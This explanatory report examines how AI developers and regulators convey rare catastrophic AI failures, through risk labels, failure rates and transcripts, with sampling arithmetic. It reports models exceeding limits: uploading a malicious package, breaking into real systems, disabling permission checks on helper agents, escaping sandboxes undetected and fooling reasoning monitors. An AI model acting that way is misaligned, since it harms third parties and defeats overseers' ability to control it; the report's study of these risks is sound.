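# Reporting rare catastrophic AI failures to decision-makers: stated probabilities compared with sampled outcomes

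## Two ways to tell someone about a rare failure

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, publish documents on how those models might cause harm. Regulators, company boards and the public use these documents to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the failures that worry them most are usually rare. A developer can tell readers how often a rare failure happens, or let them read what the model did, run by run. Psychologists have known since the early 2000s that people often choose differently depending on which of these ways they learn about a risk. It is an open question whether the same is true of people who oversee AI.

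Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a customer's records without permission once in every 10,000 runs. Two officials must each decide whether to require a costly safeguard. One reads a single sentence giving the failure rate as 0.01% of runs. The other reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts, each a record of one run's inputs, outputs and actions and, where available, the model's written reasoning. None shows an unauthorized deletion, which is unsurprising because a sample of this size will miss so rare a failure about 99.5% of the time. Which official will act as if the risk is larger?

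Psychologists who study gambles would expect the official who read the rate to treat the deletion as more likely. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, summarize the usual finding that people who read the probability of a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who have only watched outcomes tend to choose as if it were less likely. For events at 5% or below, the average gap in choices is about 13 percentage points. This prediction applies loosely at best here, because laboratory gambles count a 10% chance as rare and the deletion is a thousand times rarer than that. The official with the transcripts also has no particular reason to suspect that the agent deletes records.

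### Description, experience and what lies between

People can learn about a risk by description, from a statement of its outcomes and their probabilities in words, numbers or charts, or by experience, from seeing outcomes one after another without being told their probabilities. The description–experience gap is the difference between the choices people make after learning about the same risk in these two ways.

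For example, at the low end of the estimates, 2 in every 10,000 children who receive the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have a seizure brought on by fever. A parent can read that figure in a leaflet. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a physician relying only on her own practice would have to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing one such seizure. The physician may well be less worried than the parent, although she knows far more about vaccines.

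Officials could receive the deletion failure in several formats:

| Format | What the official receives |
|---|---|
| Stated rate | "The agent deletes records without permission in 0.01% of runs" |
| Described sample | A written count of what a sample contained, such as "0 deletions in 50 runs" |
| Random transcripts | 50 full records, a chance draw from all runs of a test or deployment |
| Selected transcripts | One or more records that somebody chose because they show something notable, usually a failure |
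| Simulated outcomes | Outcomes that a computer draws from a stated 1-in-10,000 chance and shows one at a time |

The official with 50 transcripts differs from her colleague both in what she knows about frequency and in how she learned it. A described sample helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Someone who reads only "0 deletions in 50 runs" has the same information about frequency as the official but has not read the transcripts. Experimenters call this arrangement yoking, in which one group reads a description of exactly what another group saw (Hertwig and Erev, 2009, *The description–experience gap in risky choice*). If the yoked groups still choose differently, chance variation in the sample cannot fully explain the difference.

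Reading transcripts only partly resembles learning from experience. The closest laboratory design is the sampling paradigm, in which a person clicks on two buttons as often as she likes, sees one payoff per click without winning or losing anything, and then makes a single choice that counts. An official reading transcripts also sees outcomes without suffering them, but a transcript can run to many pages and include the model's reasoning, while a click shows only one number. Hertwig and Wulff place description and experience at opposite ends of a continuum, with stories closer to experience than statistics are. Simulated outcomes resemble the laboratory draws more closely than transcripts do, but they add no evidence because the computer generates them from a probability that someone entered.

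How transcripts are chosen matters as much as how many there are. In a random sample, the share of transcripts that contain a failure is an estimate of how often the failure happens. A selected transcript can show how a failure unfolds without showing how often it happens. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the transcript of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model's written reasoning contained repeated statements that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in the environment that it was using the real internet. An official can learn a good deal from this transcript about how such a failure comes about, but to learn anything about the rate she would have to know how many other runs there were and what happened in them.

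*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), found that random conversations predicted the direction of change in a new model's misbehavior better than prompts selected because they had caused failures before. The researchers took a uniform random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply in each, and counted the misbehavior. They then looked at the kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered and whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the random conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time, while forecasts from the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers call their method deployment simulation, but it produces actual responses from the model, so an official who read them would be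 reading random transcripts, not simulated outcomes.

### Three quantities that sound alike

The failure rate is the share of runs or conversations in which a model does a specified harmful thing. For the agent that deletes records, it is 0.01%.

The chance of at least one failure across a deployment also depends on the number of runs. If every run fails independently with the same probability *p*, then *n* runs produce *n* × *p* failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 10% over 1,000 runs and 63% over 10,000. Over a million runs it is practically 100%, and the average number of failures is 100. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn test results into expected incidents, and finds that models with similar benchmark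 scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures. With more than a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

Some queries are riskier than others, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing the harmful behavior, and multiply the probabilities that each one does not. They also point out that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

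The rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success can look very different in the same results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an example. (A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.) An automated attacker tried to hijack Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 2 of the 14 scenarios, or 14%.

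A catastrophe probability is the judged chance that deploying a model leads to a catastrophe. Unlike either of these figures, it can't be counted from transcripts. Developers argue for it in risk reports, which cover how large the catastrophic risk from their models is. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, Anthropic considered how AI models might sabotage the organizations that use them. It judged serious harm very unlikely if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people closely reviewed what they did, but "highly plausible" if models worked like senior technical staff with very little oversight. It judged the actual risk to be "very low but not negligible."

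Readers can easily confuse a rate with a judgment of this kind, because the two often appear within a few pages of each other. In the summary of the September system card, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) at "low rather than very low." A page later, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. Anthropic attributed the change of label to its own greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and did not say how the label related to the percentage.

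Transcripts give direct evidence only about the failure rate. Estimating the chance of at least one failure also requires forecasting the number of runs and assuming that they will resemble the sample. That assumption can be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues tracked a behavior they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for one model but later found 35.2. They believe the main reason was that their test setup did not faithfully reproduce the real one.

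Estimating the probability of a catastrophe takes further judgments about whether anyone would stop a failure in time and how far the damage would spread. The estimate also has to allow for failures that nobody has seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit on the probability that the next run contains a new kind of failure. They note that a developer may not see every kind, however long it watches. Their limit is also a probability per run, and it does not measure how bad the unseen failure would be.

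### Wrong estimates and wrong weights

People overweight a rare event when they choose as if it were more likely than it is, and underweight it when they choose as if it were less likely. For example, someone might be offered a choice between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. Both are worth £1 on average, so a person who values money in proportion to its amount, and treats 10% as 10%, has no reason to prefer either. Most people who read this description take the gamble, while most people who learn about the options by drawing outcomes take the certain pound, according to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*. Prospect theory, an influential psychological account of choice under risk, represents such preferences by converting each probability into a decision weight and multiplying the outcome by that weight. If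 people value money in proportion to its amount, those who take the gamble behave as if the weight on the £10 were above 0.1.

Different errors can lead people to act as if a rare failure were more likely than it is. An official who reads 0.01% and remembers it as 1% has misestimated the risk. An official who remembers 0.01% correctly but demands the safeguards he would think proportionate at 1% has misweighted it, because he gives a correct estimate too much influence on his choice. Both might demand the same safeguards, so an observer would have to ask each for an estimate to tell them apart. A clearer document might help the first official remember the number but do nothing for the second, who remembers it correctly and is too frightened by it.

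The official with 50 clean transcripts fits neither description neatly. If she concludes that deletions almost never happen and waives the safeguard, her decision is consistent with what she saw. But Hertwig and Wulff define weights relative to the objective probability, not the frequency a person experienced, so by their definition she may still underweight the risk. The cause would be sampling error, the difference between how often an event appears in a sample and its true probability. Hertwig and Erev report that participants in sampling experiments estimated the frequencies they had seen about correctly, or slightly too high, so their choices did not result from thinking rare events were even rarer than their samples showed.

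People can give a rare failure too much or too little weight only if there is a right amount. In a gamble, the experimenter knows that amount. For the deletion failure, an agency could estimate it roughly. A million runs a year would produce about 100 deletions, and if each cost $5,000 to fix, a safeguard that prevented them all would be worth up to $500,000 a year. An official who insisted on spending $5 million a year would be acting as if the failure rate were ten times as high, unless he cared about something the estimate leaves out, such as public trust.

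No such benchmark exists for a catastrophe probability, because nobody knows the true value. Researchers can still give comparable groups the same evidence in different formats and see whether their decisions differ. A difference would show that the format affected the decisions, but not which group decided better. Early research on the gap mostly looked only for such differences, and *Experience and rationality under risk* notes that the term originally referred mainly to differences in choices, not to measured probability weights. The two officials would make a poor test because they hold different evidence and might reasonably disagree. Comparing the 50 transcripts with a described sample of the same 50 runs would be fairer, although the transcripts would still contain detail that the count omits.

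### Where the question comes from

Greg Barron and Ido Erev published early experiments on the gap in 2003. A year later, they and two colleagues, Ralph Hertwig and Elke Weber, published *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, which introduced much of the subject's vocabulary. They contrasted decisions for which people can consult a summary of the risk, such as a weather forecast or drug-package insert, with decisions for which people usually have only their own experience, such as whether to cross a busy street or back up a hard drive. They concluded by calling for two different theories of risky choice.

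AI risk reports are much newer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Further reports followed in 2026, and in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

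Nobody appears to have tested whether officials decide differently when an AI risk is given to them as a stated probability or as a set of transcripts. Conclusions about AI therefore have to rest largely on evidence from other fields, including gambling experiments and trials in medicine and investment. That evidence applies better to failure rates than to catastrophe probabilities, because a reader can either be told a failure rate or see it in a large enough sample. Hertwig and Wulff write that research on the gap "is mute" about situations in which people have neither experience of a risk nor a valid way to quantify it.

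## What risk reports and rules now give their readers

Frontier developers' risk reports now convey the risk of catastrophe almost entirely through description, often a label of two or three words. System cards add rates and counts from tests. Developers select most of the transcripts that reach the public and release them after something has gone wrong. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice also promise to give a regulator random samples of what their models did in tests, but they don't have to show those samples to anyone else.

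### Anthropic's labels

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models' own misaligned actions in the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the company-wide risk reports of February and August 2026, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The latest rating is in the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the card, agreed "tentatively" with the rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

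| Date | Models | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "low" |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

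Anthropic does not attach a probability to these labels where it states them. The closest figure it gives is for severity. In its February risk report, it gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that likelihood is *C* without sabotage, and that sabotage which raises it by half happens with probability *q*. Sabotage then adds 0.5 × *q* × *C* to the chance of catastrophe, but readers have no value for *q* or *C*. The addition is a hundred times as large if *q* is 1 in 100 as it is if *q* is 1 in 10,000, and a reasonable person could call either probability "very low."

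Anthropic judged Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but still called the risk "very low". Readers can rank the models by risk, but they cannot tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tripled.

Anthropic also changed what it was rating, so the two labels cover somewhat different risks. In February it counted "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, and the harm it considered was a later catastrophe. In April it left out "honest mistakes" and considered "significantly harmful" outcomes, a wider class.

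Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" without a change of model. In the July 24 system card for Claude Opus 5, it said it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards. Three weeks later Anthropic published the rating of "low," which covered the models it had on July 15, and gave greater uncertainty as the reason. A reader who sees only the new rating cannot tell whether Anthropic raised its best estimate of the risk or only became less sure of that estimate.

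In February, Anthropic had stated the level of risk separately from its uncertainty for at least one risk. It rated the danger that moderately resourced groups would make novel chemical or biological weapons with its models as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty." The same summary table rated automated research and development (R&D) "very low," and both sabotage and the making of already known weapons "very low but not negligible." On the next page, Anthropic summed up all four risks as "low." When Axios reported in August that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low," it left out "but not negligible."

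Anthropic sometimes also uses "very low" for the rate of failures it can count, rather than for the probability of a catastrophe. A June 2026 system card reported "very low rates of over-refusal," meaning that its models seldom refused harmless requests.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Anthropic split the risk from Mythos Preview into two parts, because a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assessed the model's alignment to judge the chance of an attempt, and its own monitoring and security to judge the chance of success.

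Anthropic made the argument more formal in August. It distinguished known misalignment, which it had already observed, from severe misalignment that it might have missed. It then divided the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is a product of three factors:

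risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

The unmitigated share is the part that monitoring and other safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic added the three products together and argued separately that little risk came from misalignment that someone had deliberately engineered or from routes to harm that it had not considered. It filled in the factors with words:

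| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Judged together with harm | Low | Low |

This is more useful than the word "low" alone, since a reader who distrusts Anthropic's monitoring can disagree with the last column and accept the rest. But it doesn't produce a number, and combining verbal probabilities can widen disagreements. For example, Anthropic called unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated." One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5% chance of occurring and a 60% chance of mitigation, which leaves a 2% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another reader who accepts every step of the same argument might read them as 0.1%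 and 80%, which leaves 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

Anthropic also worded its overall conclusion, "very unlikely," more strongly than the conclusions of the four claims supporting it, which it worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." The claims were about its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave, its training process and its alignment tests. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, if four checks each miss severe misalignment a quarter of the time, and their misses are independent, all four will miss it in only one case out of 256.

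Anthropic's reasons are not fully independent, because much of the argument relies on models being unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. If there were a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four checks, the checks would together miss it slightly more than 10% of the time. The strength of the final verbal rating depends heavily on that assumption, but readers can't tell this from the rating.

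### What METR needed to check the labels

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI risks, has reviewed several of these reports. It has mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but it often relied on material that ordinary readers don't have. The two organizations also used different terms at first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used "low" for a risk that Anthropic had called "very low but not negligible."

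Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report, along with other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found some of the supporting claims weak. It thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated February 11 and March 3.

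Anthropic wrote that none of its three main claims about Opus 4.6 was enough by itself to rule out dangerous goals. It based its conclusion on all three together, and conceded that its case against misbehavior limited to particular situations was weaker. The phrase "very low but not negligible" conveys none of this, although a regulator might well want to know which part of the case is most likely to fail.

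In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, METR agreed with the February section that the risk was very low, but found that the section's evidence did not adequately establish this. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it had its own estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. Someone with only the published section could have accepted the "very low" label on trust, but could not have confirmed it from the evidence there. As with the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) issued an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public text.

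Reviewers' access has varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the August section on automated R&D, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact.

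With that greater access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with the label that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, an important point that the label left out. Developers use such a threshold to decide when to take a risk more seriously, before the risk itself is high. An official deciding whether to act now might care more about whether the models had crossed the threshold than about the label.

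Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about a later model, Mythos 5.2. He disputed Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed the threshold for automated R&D, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to three. He called the ratings in general "a function of vibes," meaning that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgment call, though he thought the resulting decisions were usually good. For biological risks, he wanted Anthropic to specify what test result would have changed its decision, which a reader could check without converting any label into a probability.

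A prominent label can also draw attention away from the rest of a document. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report led with the change to "low." The outlet thought a disclosure about missing safeguards against biological weapons was more serious. The 133 million in its headline is the number of conversations without the filters, whether or not anything dangerous happened in them, so it isn't a failure rate either.

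### Rates, counts and transcripts from developers

Anthropic's system cards put labels next to test results, which are given as rates and counts, such as two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. Its incident investigations also include transcripts. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Mythos 5 attempt a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and discusses the other eight separately.

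That assessment describes a sample of runs and includes a selected transcript. The count of 9 in 43 keeps readers from assuming that every run went like the long transcript. But the count comes from one challenge under unusual conditions, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 does such things in a fifth of all its work.

How common an incident appears depends heavily on the total the developer compares it with. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfigured test connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, chosen because Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have access, and Anthropic discovered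 the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model with an open internet connection will break into something. To estimate that, a reader would need to know how many runs had a connection and gave the model a comparable opportunity.

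OpenAI's public material is a similar mixture. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it assesses severe risks, uses the labels "High" and "Critical," which describe what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. In August, for example, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues produced rates per 100,000 conversations. OpenAI also publishes selected individual incidents. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported six more in September.

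Google DeepMind likewise sets "critical capability levels," at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, assessed the model against these levels area by area and gave test results such as the number of cybersecurity challenges it solved. A statement that a model has not reached a level is easy to understand, but it doesn't give a failure rate or the probability of a catastrophe. A model could be below every level and still do something harmful in one run out of a thousand.

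METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives readers some information about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from a single outside source. The four companies took part in this pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

Random transcripts are the hardest of these formats to find in public. Developers have reason to withhold them because real conversations contain private information and some test transcripts could help people misuse a model. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. It makes the removed text available to its technical staff and some outside reviewers, and asks those reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

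### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 Code of Practice, offers them a voluntary way to comply. Its drafters assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code.

Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. They may present the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. A score can be one word, such as "moderate," and a matrix can pair a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high," or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Given identical evidence, one company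 could therefore send the regulator a single adjective and another a full probability distribution, and both formats would be acceptable.

The Code gives companies similar freedom in how they present forecasts. Under Measure 1.1, companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of their existing models. They may use date ranges or probability distributions, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Such a distribution describes when a more dangerous model might arrive, not how likely that model is to cause a catastrophe.

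Measure 7.3 goes beyond description. It covers the Model Report, a document that signatories send to the European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Besides the results of every relevant evaluation and an explanation of how it was done, the company must provide:

- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which can include trajectories, the Code's word for transcripts;
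- any particular trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk;
- a sufficiently large number of further random samples from an evaluation, if the AI Office asks for them.

The AI Office receives a stated estimate, random transcripts and selected transcripts for the same model. The random transcripts are meant to help the Office interpret test results independently. They are much less useful for estimating how often a rare failure happens, because five transcripts will almost always miss it. They also come from tests, where a model may behave differently than it does in use.

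Selected trajectories have a different weakness, because the company initially decides which ones are informative and may not recognize an important one. The AI Office can check by using its right to request more random samples, provided it has people to read them. The experts who led the chapter's drafting were worried about staffing when they finished it. They praised the AI Office's staff but called for many more, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

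The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They have no duty to publish the random samples, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. A member of the public may therefore read only that a risk is "moderate", while an AI Office official can also read the transcripts.

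### Disclosure rules in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a probability, a failure rate or transcripts, so a verbal label with a summary of the reasoning can be enough. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

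SB 53 defines catastrophe more narrowly and concretely than Anthropic does, as specified kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In its February risk report, Anthropic used "catastrophic" for threats on the scale of human extinction or "fundamental destabilization of global systems," and left the statutory definition to separate compliance documents. A Californian official who reads "very low" in the risk report therefore cannot infer that Anthropic gives the same rating to an accident that kills 60 people.

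New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Each incident report will give officials a selected case without indicating how often such incidents occur.

The federal government has developed its own framework for evaluating what frontier models can do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, that the White House had announced the framework but was not releasing it publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot check which formats, if any, the government asks developers to use under it.

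## What a set of transcripts can reveal about a rare failure

Random transcripts are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. Five transcripts, the minimum the EU Code requires for each evaluation, will usually include a failure that happens in two out of five runs, but almost never one that happens in one out of a thousand. Simple formulas give the number of transcripts a reader would need, and researchers have found ways to forecast failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. All of these calculations assume that the sampled runs resemble the runs that matter, which may not be true of the worst failures.

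### How many transcripts a reader needs

A random sample of *n* transcripts works like a small deployment of *n* runs. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* transcripts are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the reader sees at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Failure rate | Chance that five transcripts include a failure | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
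|---|---|---|
| 39% | 92% | 7 |
| 3.1% | 15% | 96 |
| 0.8% | 4% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | about 30,000 |

The last column comes from setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5%, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. For the agent that deletes records once in 10,000 runs, the official with 50 transcripts would need about 30,000. Reading them at ten minutes each would take her 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

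The same arithmetic shows which failure rates a clean sample can rule out. If *n* transcripts contain no failure, the usual 95% standard rules out rates above about 3/*n*, because higher rates would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty clean transcripts give an upper limit of about 6%, which is 600 times the agent's true rate. The approximation is poor for very small samples. By the exact calculation, an official at the AI Office who reads five random transcripts and finds nothing wrong can rule out only failure rates above 45%.

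This limit is based only on the transcripts. An official with other reasons to think the failure is rare, such as results from a similar model, can sensibly believe that the rate is far below 6%, but the 50 transcripts alone do not show that.

### Right on average, wrong for almost everyone

Suppose that a model fails once in 1,000 runs, and that 1,000 officials each read a different random set of 100 transcripts. About 905 of them see no failure, about 90 see one, and about 5 see two or more. Together they see about 100 failures in 100,000 transcripts, which is the correct rate. But no single official sees the correct rate, because the failure rate in 100 transcripts can only be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. If they took their samples at face value, about nine in ten would conclude that the failure never happens, and the rest would conclude that it is at least ten times as common as it really is.

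When *n* × *p*, the number of transcripts times the failure rate, is below about 0.7, more than half of readers see no failures. The typical reader's sample then understates the risk even though the sampling is fair, as also happens when people draw their own small samples in laboratory gambles. The minority who see a failure may be far more alarmed than the rate justifies.

How an agency divides the reading affects this error. If ten officials read the same 100 transcripts, their agreement adds no information about the failure rate, because they all saw the same sample. If each reads a different 100 and they combine their counts, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in the 1,000 transcripts, assuming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

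### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The same formulas apply to Anthropic's July 2026 search of its cybersecurity tests. The search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems, or about one per 47,000 runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the expected number in 141,006 runs were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more, and if it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both expected numbers by 141,006 gives a 95% interval for the rate from about 1 in 228,000 to about 1 in 16,000, and the top of that range is 14 times the bottom.

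The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, and four of those six affected the same organization. A reader who drew five transcripts at random would have about a 1 in 4,700 chance of finding at least one of the six. If each incident had been a single run, the chance would have been about 1 in 9,400. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, she would have to read about 55,000 transcripts. Anthropic later said that the incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so their transcripts would not be quick to read.

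Counting six runs instead of three incidents doubles the rate, to about 1 in 23,500. It also narrows the interval, but the extra precision is false, because four runs of the same exercise against the same target are much weaker evidence about the rate than four unrelated incidents would be.

The failure rate depends on which runs the denominator includes. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access," but a connection may actually have been open in far fewer. If one run in ten had an open connection, the rate among those runs would be ten times as high. In a letter to Anthropic on September 2, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had still not fully answered his question about the period, models and types of evaluation that the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, a reader can't tell how far the rate applies to the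 newest models. A reader who adds the fourth incident to the numerator would also need to add the transcripts that the first search missed to the denominator.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs (21%) went wrong, about 5,000 times the rate of six in 141,006. The counts cover different models and somewhat different kinds of harm, but much of the gap is probably because AISI had deliberately turned internet access on, which gave the model more opportunity to cause harm.

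Any such count also depends on someone recognizing the failures. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. AISI has tested a monitor that checks only a model's actions. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures come from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

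The rule of three gives too low a limit on the failure rate when reviewers miss failures. If they recognize only a share *d* of failures and find none in *n* transcripts, the upper limit is about 3/(*d* × *n*). Reviewers who miss half the failures need twice as many transcripts to support the same limit.

### Forecasting failures that no transcript shows

A transcript shows whether a run failed, but not how likely it was to fail. A clean transcript looks the same whether the user's query makes the model fail one time in twenty or one time in a trillion. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces a given behavior the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment.

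Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
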